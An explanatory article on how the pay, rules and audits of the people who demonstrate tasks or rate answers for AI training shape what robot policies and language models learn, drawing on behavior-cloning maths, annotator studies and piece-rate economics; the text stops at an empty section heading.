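# How Demonstrator Incentives and Labor Conditions Shape What AI Systems Learn

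## What demonstrators do and how a model copies them

Imitation learning trains an AI system on records of what people do. A robot arm can learn to pour coffee from recordings of a person steering it, and a chatbot can learn to answer questions from example answers that people wrote. A demonstrator is a person whose actions or answers a model learns to imitate. A rater instead scores or compares outputs that a model has already produced, and the developer then trains the model toward the ones raters prefer.

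Companies pay people to do both kinds of work, under terms that cover pay, pace, rules, how results are checked and how workers are hired. Those terms may change how a person pours, folds or writes, but the recording includes only the movement or the sentence, without the reason for it. How much the terms affect the trained system depends on what people do in these jobs and on exactly what training copies.

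### The kinds of work

Teleoperation means steering a robot remotely, or by puppeteering, while a computer records its sensor readings and movements. Fernando Flores, who works for the San Francisco company Encord, can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee this way. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes how Flores moves mechanical controllers to make nearby robot arms pick up the pot, pour, and put it back. He then checks for spills, empties the mug into the pot by hand and starts over, hundreds of times. *RoboCrowd* (Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used a rig called ALOHA, on which the operator holds two "leader" arms and two "follower" arms repeat the motion. Each demonstration is stored as a sequence of observations, each paired with the action that went with it. Operators don't have to be in the same room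 as the robot. Tutor Intelligence, a Massachusetts company, runs a hundred robots with operators in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines.

Other demonstrators film themselves, with no robot present. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a housewife in Chennai, straps a smartphone to her head and slices mangoes for 250 rupees (just over two dollars) an hour of video. If her hands leave the picture, the phone blares "hands not detected", according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). In Nigeria, a medical student called Zeus makes his bed in front of an iPhone. *The Gig Workers who are Training Humanoid Robots at Home* (Kim, 2026) describes him moving slowly and carefully to keep his hands in the frame.

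Video of people costs less than teleoperation because nobody has to buy a robot, but it contains no robot actions. Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026) points out that developers still have to translate the human movements into ones that suit the robot's body. Cameras also do not record force or grip. Some vendors narrow the gap between human and robot movements. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reported that staff at the Indian company Objectways wear head cameras and hold claws like a robot's while screwing bottle lids on and off about a hundred times.

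For language models, demonstrations are written text. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes Katya, a former journalist and content marketer who took a job through Mercor, a company that sells training data. She joined several hundred people who made up questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made it ideal. One task took hours. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it some days later.

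Raters judge answers, which is shorter, more repetitive work. A worker in India spent about five hours a day for three days comparing pairs of answers on the platform Outlier, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. The screen typically offers a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. Developers like this format because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

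### Who sets the pay and the rules

Developers usually buy data from a vendor, a company that hires or contracts the workers. The developer and vendor agree on the price, quantity and instructions. For ratings, Lambert describes the two sides signing a contract and then agreeing on long documents full of corner cases and priorities, before the vendor starts delivering weekly batches. A typical contract might run six weeks, and a small one costs around $500,000. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Vendors sell robot data by the hour or by the request. Encord charges up to $1,000 per hour of data, and Objectways' clients order particular scenes, such as folding clothes or making a sandwich.

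The vendor then sets the worker's pay and turns the client's order into rules for the work. Micro1, a Californian vendor, sends each of its roughly 4,000 household filmers a head mount, filming instructions and a list of chores. Yang reported in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that Micro1 expects them to alternate between tasks and submit at least ten hours of video a week. A listing for a *Robot Teleoperator* in Austin offers $20 to $25 an hour and asks applicants to "meet and exceed our benchmarks for recording data".

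Pay varies widely even for similar work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own count for December 2026, compares advertised rates for roles open to US residents. For the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. At the top of the range, recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Rest of World reported that Gao Bo, who films her chores in China's Shandong province, earns 20 yuan, about three dollars.

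Sometimes the terms are not written down. The staffing company Instawork offered shopkeepers in a Bengaluru market 300 rupees an hour to wear a camera while they worked, but within days most were getting 200. Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, found no signed contract and no worker who had heard of the cut in advance. Instawork's spokesperson said that all contributors review the rate before they accept.

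The number of intermediaries between workers and AI developers varies. Qanat Consulting Services, a subcontractor in Andhra Pradesh, supplies recordings from some 2,000 contributors to about a dozen larger data firms, including Objectways. Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month packing aprons at a textile factory in Karur, wears a camera because her workplace told her to. Nobody had told her what the footage was for until a reporter did. Some developers collect data themselves. OpenAI, for example, has advertised for a manager to run its robot data collection and oversee both the workforce and the vendors.

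In the common arrangement, then, the developer has much more influence over the instructions than over the pay. A lab that buys footage by the hour may not know whether the people in it earned an hourly wage or a piece rate, meaning pay per completed or accepted item. Workers may not know who the buyer is, either. Katya's managers referred to the buyer only as "the client".

### The behavior-cloning objective

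A policy is the trained rule by which a system chooses actions from what it observes. Behavior cloning produces a policy by training a model to give high probability to the action that a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. In the notation of Mirchandani and colleagues, with the subscripts dropped, training minimizes

−E[log π(a | o)]

Here o is an observation, which is all the information the system has at one moment, such as a robot arm's camera images and joint positions. The action the demonstrator took at that moment is a, for example the next position of each joint. The policy is π, and π(a | o) is the probability it gives to action a when the observation is o. (For robots this is a probability density, because movements vary continuously.) E is the average over all recorded pairs of observation and action, and log is the natural logarithm.

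Because of the minus sign, a higher probability gives a lower number. A pair adds about 2.3 to the average if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.1, and about 1.8 if it gave 0.165 (figures from *The Craft of Post-Training*, No Starch Press, 2026). At a probability of 1, the pair adds nothing. Training changes a neural network's weights step by step to lower the average.

The objective has no term for success, speed or quality, so a clumsy movement in the data set counts as much as a deft one. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021), a paper on a game-playing agent, concludes that a cloned policy can do no better than its demonstrator. It may do worse, partly because its small errors compound and lead it into situations that nobody recorded.

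Behavior cloning for language models is called supervised fine-tuning. The observation is the question plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback) explains that developers generally count only the model's errors in predicting the answer, so the model doesn't learn from the question's text. It also reports that large sets of machine-written answers now work best for most tasks. Developers now want human writers mainly for questions and for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

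### A worked example

Suppose that 100 demonstrators reach for the same sock from the same starting position. Seventy grasp it once. Thirty fumble, let go and grasp again. Count the whole short movement as one action, much as many robot policies predict a chunk of movement at a time. Let p be the probability that the policy gives to the fumble, which leaves 1 − p for the clean grasp. The objective is then

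−0.7 log(1 − p) − 0.3 log p

and it reaches its lowest value, about 0.61, at p = 0.3. A policy that had almost dropped the fumble, with p = 0.05, would come out at 0.93, so training pushes it back toward 0.3. This holds well beyond socks. With unlimited data, minimizing the objective is equivalent to making the policy's distribution of actions match the demonstrators' as closely as the model allows, as Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, set out.

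If the robot samples its actions from the distribution it learned, it fumbles in about 30 of 100 attempts. That figure holds only if training found the right distribution, which does not always happen. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes policies that settled almost entirely on one of two ways of pushing an object, although both were equally common in the training data.

If the robot always takes the most likely action, it never fumbles, even though 30 of the 100 demonstrators did, but it would fumble every time if 51 of them had.

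Some policies output a single action instead of a distribution, and training minimizes the squared distance between that action and the demonstrated one. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) explains that this is the same objective with the added assumption that the demonstrated actions form one bell-shaped cluster. The output that minimizes squared error is the mean of the demonstrated actions. Suppose that half a second after first contact, the gripper is shut in the seventy clean grasps and has reopened to 40 millimetres in the thirty fumbles. The mean is 12 millimetres, a width that no demonstrator used and that is too wide to hold a sock.

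Datres and colleagues write that demonstrators can act differently in the same situation because of personal style, equally good options, or factors missing from the observation. Pay belongs among the missing factors. A camera image does not show whether the person was on a piece rate, so a policy cannot distinguish a fumble caused by hurrying from one caused by bad luck, and it learns a mixture of both.

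### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Suppose that all 100 demonstrators aim for the middle of the sock and miss by about 5 millimetres, each in a random direction. The average of their grasps misses by only about half a millimetre, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. With 10,000 demonstrations, it falls to about a twentieth of a millimetre. A policy that outputs the mean can therefore be steadier than any of the people it copied, which is an exception to the ceiling in the Counter-Strike paper. A policy that samples from the range of demonstrated grasps will still scatter around the middle of the sock as the demonstrators did.

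A systematic error is a deviation that many demonstrations share, and more data of the same kind does not average it away. If everyone grasps 5 millimetres too far to the left, the mean of 10,000 grasps is also 5 millimetres too far to the left. Similarly, another 10,000 demonstrations collected under the same conditions would add about 3,000 fumbles, and the model would learn to reproduce the 30 percent fumble rate more exactly.

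A demonstrator can do the job well and still introduce "error". Zeus follows the rules of his job by moving his hands slowly, but people don't make beds that way when no camera is running. Terms of work are a likely source of such deviations because a vendor applies the same rate, quota and filming rules to thousands of people.

### How ratings become a reward

Raters' choices take a different route into the model. The developer first trains a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, a score, for any answer. The standard method, which Lambert derives step by step, uses a formula from 1952 called the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is

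1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50 percent. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73 percent, and a lead of two raises it to 88. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices. The developer then trains the chatbot by trial and error to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

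Training against a reward model can amplify small habits that cloning would only copy. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time, a model cloned from their picks would write the longer kind about 60 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to the same picks scores the longer answer about 0.4 points higher, and training to raise the score favors that answer every time, limited only by the penalty.

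The lists of criteria that Katya and her colleagues wrote meet a similar need. 凤凰网 explains that a program can check whether code runs but not whether advertising copy is good, so AI companies pay professionals to write criteria for judging it.

### From terms of work to model behavior

The claim that pay and working conditions shape what a model does rests on four premises.

1. The terms of work change the demonstrations. Either the same people act differently when the terms change (an incentive effect), or different people take, keep or get the job (a selection effect). The premise fails if the work comes out the same whatever the terms.

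2. The changed behavior gets past the audit, meaning any check that accepts, rejects or scores an item before it enters the training set. Audits can be severe. Flores deletes the record when he spills, and the founder of Objectways told Yang that only about half the footage his contractors submit is usable. The premise fails for whatever the audit catches, so spilled coffee may never reach the client while slow pouring does.

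3. Training reproduces the behavior. It will not if the deviations are independent and average out, or if only a minority has the habit and the policy takes the likeliest action. With filmed chores, the habit can also vanish when developers translate human movement into robot movement. In the case of raters, the premise is that the reward model picks up their habit, and it fails if the scores do not reflect it.

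4. Later training leaves some of the behavior in place. Most language models go through further stages after fine-tuning, and the RLHF Book states that these can repair some of the noise in the fine-tuning data. If they also remove habits that demonstrators share, the premise fails.

All four have to hold for the same behavior. A piece rate may make people hurry, but we can't infer anything about a robot from that if the audit rejects hurried work. We also can't use evidence that policies copy hurry to draw conclusions about pay if the demonstrators were never in a rush. Outsiders can seldom trace one habit through all four. Labs rarely publish the instructions they give to vendors, and Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls the link from data to behavior in commercial models "largely unaudited".

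## How closely models copy the habits of particular demonstrators

If training reproduces workers' habits along with the task, a model should do better on items from people whose work it was trained on than on equally hard items from other people. Researchers can test this wherever a data set records who made each item. The main language tests date from 2019 and 2022 and used models that are tiny by today's standards. The robot studies run up to 2026, but most compare only a few operators.

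### Models that recognize the writer

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) uses three datasets written by crowd workers. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. BERT, a 2018 model, had to pick the right answer. Because BERT read the workers' text but did not learn to produce it, these experiments can show that a model picks up the regularities of particular writers, but not that it would write like them.

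The researchers first put a code identifying the writer in front of every question. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6 to 55.3 percent, could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Identifying the writer improved the model's answers, which would not happen if the writers were interchangeable.

BERT could often identify who wrote an example without being given the writer's code. The researchers trained it to name the five most productive writers in each dataset and scored it from 0 to 1, with both misses and false alarms lowering the score. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, where five people wrote about 70 percent of the questions, but below 0.5 on MNLI, where the top five wrote only 22 percent of the examples.

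To test models on contributors absent from the training data, Geva and colleagues held back all the questions by a group of five minor contributors, trained on everyone else's, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five such groups. On the other two datasets, it fell for about half the groups and rose for the rest, but the CommonsenseQA figures varied so much between runs that we can conclude little from them.

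A drop like this could also occur if the unseen writers' questions were harder. To test this, the researchers held back the questions of each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10 to 30 percent of them into the training set, replacing an equal number of other questions. If the held-back questions were just harder, training on a few of them should have made little difference. Accuracy on each writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely changed on MNLI. The researchers suggest that MNLI's size (some 400,000 examples) and more even spread of work among writers made the model less dependent on any one of them.

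That suggests the effect is more likely today when models learn from small batches of writing by a few specialists, which in this respect resemble OpenBookQA more than MNLI. However, these models are vastly larger than BERT and have learned far more about language before training on any paid examples.

### Writers who take shortcuts

*Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) examines habits that save writers effort. The researchers hired 73 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to read short Wikipedia passages and write a difficult multiple-choice question with four options about each. They collected 1,225 questions and logged the writers' keystrokes and working time. Each writer earned $4 for a batch of four questions, which the researchers expected to take about 15 minutes.

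They then computed six signs of shortcut-taking for each writer, plus a combined score. To test whether these were related to how the writers think, they gave them puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp, so the lamp costs $25, not $50. Among the 49 writers who completed the puzzles, those with more signs of shortcut-taking tended to do worse, and the combined score correlated most strongly with the results.

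In their main experiment, Malaviya and colleagues ranked the writers on each measure, trained a model on questions by the most shortcut-prone third, and tested it on the other writers' questions. For comparison, they trained on the same number of questions, between 332 and 415, from randomly chosen writers. The table gives the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly.

| Shortcut | Sign of it | Trained on shortcut-prone writers | Trained on random writers |
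|---|---|---|---|
| Low time | Little time spent on the question | 84.27 | 87.42 |
| Low effort | Short questions or little typing | 85.06 | 88.56 |
| First option | The right answer is the first option | 87.33 | 87.92 |
| Passage position | The answer is in the first or last sentence | 84.78 | 88.07 |
| Word overlap | The writer's questions resemble one another | 86.86 | 86.64 |
| Copying | Wording comes straight from the passage | 83.75 | 86.94 |
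| Combined | One score summarizing the measures | 83.40 | 86.94 |

The gap is between 3 and 4 points for five of the seven rows, almost nothing for the first-option habit, and slightly reversed for word overlap. These differences are small. The random-writer figures are averages of three draws that varied by about one or two points, and the shortcut figures are given without a spread. Also, when the shortcut-prone writers supply the training questions, the test questions come from more careful people and may be harder, so some of the gap could come from the test and not from what the model learned.

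A second experiment examined the questions themselves by giving models incomplete information. A model that saw the question and options without the passage still got 42 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and one that saw the passage and options without the question got 59 percent. These models did better on questions from the writers most prone to shortcuts. A model trained on such questions can learn to answer without reading the passage, but that approach fails on questions from more careful writers. Lower pay would most obviously encourage writers to spend less time and effort. Across the whole group of writers, however, those two habits were only weakly related to how easily the models with incomplete information found the answer.

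The researchers found no significant link between how often writers took shortcuts and the length of the passage, the number of names in it, or how many questions the writer had already completed. They had asked people to stop after eight batches, or about two hours of work, so serious fatigue had little chance to show. Since everyone had the same pay and instructions, the differences seem to come from the people, which makes this better evidence for a selection effect than for an incentive effect. The study did not vary the pay rate, so we don't know whether the same 73 people would have taken more shortcuts for $2. The findings also cover only one task, writing reading-comprehension questions.

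### Different vendors, different models

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of chatbots, says that example answers from different platforms and vendors can lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". Meta collected 27,540 such answers for supervised fine-tuning. The paper gives no figures for the difference in performance and no details of what any vendor paid.

Even a full list of wages would not show that pay was responsible, because vendors also differ in whom they recruit, how they train them, what their software looks like, how they pass on the client's instructions and how much work they reject. These differences tend to go together. A vendor that pays well can be more selective about applicants, and it may also spend more on checking. To isolate pay, a developer would have to change the rate while keeping the workers, instructions and checks the same,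 then train a separate model on each batch of demonstrations.

A smaller experiment at least held the items and the model fixed. Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels*, had two vendors label the same 2,000 Amazon reviews. Workers had to list what each customer said the product was good for, or leave the field empty if the review mentioned no use. The researchers also labeled the reviews themselves, then trained a copy of the same small language model on each set of labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on the researchers' labels scored 0.598, while the two vendors' models scored 0.296 and 0.179.

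The researchers found a use in about 30 percent of the reviews, while the first vendor's workers found one in 24 percent and the second's in 18 percent. The models trained on the vendors' labels also listed uses less often than the other models did, and Kohlenberg and colleagues think the empty labels are the likely reason. The workers may have left the field empty because that was the quickest answer, but they may also have been cautious or misunderstood the instructions. The comparison also favors the researchers' own labels, because the researchers wrote the guidelines and labeled the test set.

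### Skilled and unskilled robot operators

Robots give a more direct test of copying because they learn to produce the same thing the demonstrator produced. In the standard reference, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected 200 demonstrations of each task from one experienced operator and another 300 from six people who contributed 50 each. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and the less skilled operators took longer to do the same task.

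They trained two kinds of policy by behavior cloning. The plain kind uses only information from the present moment. The other has a memory, a recurrent neural network that carries information forward from earlier moments. The table gives the policies' success rates, in percent, at picking up a square nut and fitting it over a rod in simulation.

| Demonstrations | Plain policy | Policy with memory |
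|---|---|---|
| 100 from the two experienced operators | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 100 from the two adequate operators | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| 100 from the two inexperienced operators | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 200 from experienced and inexperienced | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| 200 from experienced and adequate | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| 300 from all six | 52.7 | 78.0 |
| 200 from the single experienced operator | 78.7 | 84.0 |

With equal amounts of data, policies without memory succeeded more than twice as often when trained on the experienced pair's demonstrations as when trained on the inexperienced pair's. For policies with memory, the ratio was about 1.7. The size of the difference also depended on the task. Every policy trained on human demonstrations by either of these methods learned to lift a small cube without fail, whether it learned from one expert or all six people. For moving a can between bins, memory reduced the gap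 in success rate between the best and worst pairs to 7 percentage points.

The fourth row gives the best reason not to worry too much about clumsy demonstrators. Adding 100 inexperienced demonstrations to 100 experienced ones lowered the plain policy from 58.7 to 46.7 percent but raised the policy with memory from 66.0 to 73.3 percent. Demonstrations from adequate operators would have helped hardly any more. Mirchandani and colleagues similarly found that demonstrations from café visitors could improve performance by up to 20 percent when a policy learned from them first and from experts afterward. Mediocre data can still teach a robot something with the right training method, but each demonstration is worth less. For both kinds of policy, 200 demonstrations by one skilled person beat 300 by the mixed group.

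Mandlekar and colleagues attribute that last result to lower-quality demonstrations and to differences in how people solve the task. Success rates alone cannot separate these causes, because a policy may fail after copying a demonstrator's mistake or after learning two good methods and getting stuck between them.

### Good demonstrations that conflict

Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) studied the second possibility in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*. One operator approached a nut by moving across the table and then down, while another moved down first and then across. Both ways work, but a policy that averages them moves diagonally toward the nut.

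The researchers trained a policy on one proficient operator's demonstrations, added a few from somebody else, and retrained it. In a simulated task of opening a drawer and putting a hammer inside, the original 25 demonstrations gave a success rate of 24.7 percent. Adding five from a new operator raised it to 38 percent. Adding five from another cut it to 4 percent, although they made up only a sixth of the data. Giving the policy memory did not reliably prevent such drops. A recurrent network's success rate fell from 43.3 to 8.7 percent with the same five harmful demonstrations, but it still performed well with those of a third operator, which had sharply reduced the ordinary policy's success rate.

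Some of these comparisons mix style with skill. For the square nut, the researchers reused Mandlekar's operators, and the one whose demonstrations did the most harm was one of the two who were only adequately skilled.

Their experiment with a real robot arm is better controlled, because the same four people supplied both the good data and the bad. The robot had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The first operator always tilted the pan forward, and a policy trained on 15 of those demonstrations succeeded 60 percent of the time. The four newcomers at first used whatever method they liked, and some tilted the pan sideways. Adding five demonstrations from one of them lowered the success rate to 30 percent on average. In one failed attempt, the robot moved both sideways and forward, apparently blending the two styles.

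The newcomers then recorded five more demonstrations with guidance. They began by watching some of the first operator's. A light then showed green or red as they moved. The system rejected any demonstration in which more than 5 percent of the actions clashed with the first operator's style, and showed them where they had gone wrong. The success rate with these demonstrations was 85 percent.

The group had only four people. All of them did the guided round second, so practice probably helped, but the gap between 30 and 85 percent is large. The newcomers' pay stayed the same between rounds, and only the instructions and the check changed. They didn't have to find a better way of serving an egg, since Gandhi and colleagues treated the first operator's way as the right one. For a company that buys demonstrations from hundreds of strangers, telling everyone to use the same method may help as much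 as finding more skillful people. Any quirks in the chosen method will also appear in all of the data.

### What operators can see and do

Newer work looks more closely at why some people's demonstrations suit a policy better than others'. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) paid 18 novices a flat 2,000 yen (about $14) each for a session of 100 attempts to put a mug in a box with a simulated robot hand. One group saw the hand as it really looks. The other groups saw only dots at its fingertips and joints, which hid less of the scene. For one of these groups, the dots on the thumb and index finger were highlighted in color.

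The group with the highlighted thumb and finger succeeded in 73.5 percent of attempts, compared with 53.3 percent for the group that saw the real hand. Four experts, who also saw the real hand, succeeded in 90 percent. The researchers reported these figures without a statistical test because the two groups had only six people each and individual results varied greatly.

Demonstrations from the highlighted group produced the worst policy of the three novice groups when the policy observed the scene through a depth camera (46.3 percent success), but the best when it observed the positions of the dots instead (57.3 percent). For the group that had seen all the dots equally emphasized, the switch made almost no difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that people act on the cues in front of them, so an operator's consistent behavior can look erratic in training data that lacks those cues. The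 two policies also had different network designs, so the gain is not due to the dots alone. Still, it suggests that how good a demonstrator someone is depends partly on whether the company gives the worker and the policy the same cues.

Other limits affect every operator's demonstrations, and better pay or more careful hiring would not remove them. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that a robot can easily turn its wrist through several full revolutions or hold an exact angle, but a person steering it finds these movements difficult or impossible. The researchers let operators call up ready-made routines for such movements. In a simulated test that added the routines to existing human demonstrations, success at inserting a peg rose from 37 to 53 percent.

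Differences between operators can also narrow as training goes on. In *I3L* (2026), a person watches the robot work and takes over when it goes wrong, and the policy then learns from these corrections. Three operators with different amounts of experience each spent three rounds teaching a robot to hang up a mug. The cumulative share of the work they did themselves fell from 16.1 to 11.8 percent for one, from 34.6 to 19.9 for another, and from 16.4 to 14.7 for the third. The operator who had intervened most ended much closer to the others. It is hard to know how much of the drop came from a better policy, because some people take over sooner than others, and an operator may also learn to trust the robot.

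### When many cheap labels match an expert

A well-known objection to this concern about individuals is that their faults cancel out if you hire enough of them. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues made this case early on in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008). They had workers on Mechanical Turk rate 100 news headlines for six emotions, such as anger and joy, and for how positive or negative the headlines were overall. Ten workers rated each headline, and all 7,000 ratings together cost two dollars. A single worker agreed with the experts less well than the experts agreed with one another, but the average of four workers was, overall, as good as one expert. The exception was fear, for which even the average of ten workers fell just short.

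The cheap ratings also worked as training data. Snow and colleagues built a simple program that predicted a headline's emotions from its words, and compared its predictions with the judgment of other experts. The correlation averaged 0.122 when one expert had supplied the training ratings and 0.191 when ten workers had. With only one worker rating per headline, it was 0.137, still slightly higher than with the expert. The researchers guessed that any one person, expert or not, has strong biases, while a set with one worker rating per headline can still come from several people. If they are right, the program trained on an expert's ratings also learned that expert's individual habits.

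Aggregation works when workers are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. If each worker answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, the majority vote of five workers will be right 84 percent of the time, and that of 25 workers 98 percent. The majority is more accurate than any one worker because workers make mistakes on different questions, and the others outvote them.

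If the 30 percent of wrong answers always fall on the same questions, because those questions are long and everybody skims them, a majority vote will get them wrong however many workers take part, and accuracy will stay at 70 percent. Voting can also amplify a common habit. If each worker at a vendor has a 60 percent chance of leaving a difficult product review blank, a majority vote among five workers will leave it blank 68 percent of the time, and a vote among 25 will do so about 85 percent of the time. Workers with the same pay rate and deadline have a reason to skip the same things.

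As a partial remedy, Snow and colleagues compared each worker's answers with a small number of expert answers and weighted the worker's later votes by how well they matched. Votes from workers who guessed had no weight, and votes from workers who were usually wrong counted against the answer they chose. This improved accuracy by an average of 4 points on one task and 3.4 on another. In principle, the method can also correct for a habit the workers share, because the experts don't have it, but only if the habit shows up on the questions the experts answered.

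All of their tasks asked for a multiple-choice answer or a number, which can be put to a vote or averaged. The method therefore carries over fairly well to raters but badly to demonstrators. Nobody can take a majority vote over five essays, and the average of two good routes to a nut may be a bad route. A developer could pay five people to answer the same prompt and keep the best answer, at five times the price, but someone would have to choose it, and the model would learn from whatever that person tends to like.

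## Pay schemes and what they reward

Two pay schemes can produce the same income per hour and still reward very different work.

### Ways of paying

Hourly pay depends only on time worked, although an employer can dismiss people who are too slow. A piece rate is paid either per attempt, for everything a worker submits, or per accepted item, for only what passes the audit. A threshold bonus is an extra sum for reaching a set level, such as 90 percent of items accepted. The bonus is the same however far a worker exceeds the level, and just missing it earns no bonus. In a contest, the reward depends on how a worker ranks against others. Rewards other than money include points, sweets, praise and the pleasure of an interesting task.

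An advertised rate does not always make clear what it rewards. A teleoperator's $20 to $25 an hour in Austin is an ordinary wage. In Chennai, Sriramyachandra earns 250 rupees, about a tenth as much, for an hour of video, whether she slices ten mangoes in that hour or thirty. Yamaguchi and colleagues paid each novice 2,000 yen for 100 attempts, successful or not, so anyone who finished sooner earned more per hour. The $4 that Malaviya and colleagues paid for a batch of four questions also rewarded speed. At the expected 15 minutes per batch, that comes to $16 an hour, but a writer who took ten minutes would have earned $24 an hour.

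### Paying for the part that is counted

Most jobs include some work that an employer can measure and some that it can't. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying for the measurable work can draw effort away from the rest. Workers have limited time and energy, so a higher reward for one part of the job gives them a reason to spend less on the others. Teachers whose salaries depend on test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out. The employer may then do better with a flat wage, even though nobody earns more by working harder.

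The argument depends on the two kinds of effort competing. If the care that gets a demonstration accepted also makes it smoother, paying for acceptance improves both. But auditors can count completed grasps fairly easily, while it is harder to measure whether a movement was natural or different from the previous one. A policy copies those features too.

Suppose a robot operator can work fast or carefully. Fast work produces 60 demonstrations an hour, of which 42 (70 percent) pass the audit. Careful work produces 40, of which 38 (95 percent) pass. The table gives the operator's hourly earnings under several schemes.

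| Scheme | Fast work | Careful work |
|---|---|---|
| $20 an hour | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 50 cents per attempt | $30.00 | $20.00 |
| 50 cents per accepted item | $21.00 | $19.00 |
| 50 cents per accepted item, minus 25 cents per rejected one | $16.50 | $18.50 |
| $15 an hour, plus $6 if at least 90 percent pass | $15.00 | $21.00 |
| $15 an hour, plus $6 for beating the other operator's number of accepted items | $21.00 | $15.00 |

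Paying only for accepted items shrinks the advantage of fast work from $10 to $2 but does not remove it. The advantage disappears only if each rejection also costs the worker something. If an accepted item pays p and a rejection costs c, fast work earns 42p − 18c and careful work earns 38p − 2c. Careful work pays better only if c is more than a quarter of p, which is 12.5 cents here.

Unpaid time can have the same effect as a fine. A fast attempt takes one minute and a careful one takes a minute and a half. If the operator also has to spend unpaid time on every rejection, for example to put the scene back in order, careful work pays better once that time exceeds 24 seconds.

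The pay scheme also determines who bears the cost of rejected work. Suppose a vendor can use about half of the footage it receives, the share that the founder of Objectways reported. If it pays 250 rupees for every hour of footage, each usable hour costs it 500. If it pays 250 rupees only for usable hours, the people who filmed the other half earn nothing for it. A vendor that sells usable hours therefore has a commercial reason to recommend pay per accepted item, while one that markets itself on careful work has a reason to recommend hourly pay, so neither company's preference is good evidence about which scheme produces better data.

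### The same workers or different ones

*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) separated incentive effects from selection effects at Safelite Glass, which installs car windshields. During 1994 and 1995, Safelite gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 20 to 36 percent, depending on what the analysis held constant. (The version published in 2000 put the gain at 44 percent.) More than half of the increase came from the average installer producing more. The rest came from selection, because Safelite kept more of its most productive installers and could hire others like them.

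Safelite's formula was

pay = max(W, be − K)

Here W is a guaranteed wage, roughly equal to the old one, e is the installer's output, b is the rate per unit and K is a fixed deduction. In Lazear's model, producing e takes effort C(e)/A, where A is the worker's ability. Under an hourly wage with a required minimum, everyone produces the minimum, since doing more brings no reward. Under the piece rate, a worker keeps going until the added effort of one more unit equals the pay for it, where C′(e)/A = b. The most able workers produce the most, earn more than before and have less reason to leave. The least able still produce the minimum for the guaranteed wage. The model therefore predicts higher average output and a wider spread between workers, and Lazear found both at Safelite.

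Both effects matter for training data. If a piece rate makes careful people hurry, a vendor can change the rate and they may slow down again, but if the rate has driven them away, the vendor has to find and train new ones. A wider spread in output also means that a few prolific people supply more of the examples, and Geva and colleagues' results suggest that a model is then more likely to depend on those people's habits.

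The Safelite result does not show that piece rates would work as well for demonstrations. According to the website Living Economics, Safelite's installers had to fix shoddy jobs at their own expense. This was possible because defects were easy to spot and a computer system traced each job to its installer. In terms of the example above, c was high. But a demonstration that is jerky yet good enough to pass the audit is never sent back to the person who recorded it. Lazear also noted that firms that keep hourly pay may get better quality and save on monitoring, but with lower output.

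### Three schemes at similar hourly earnings

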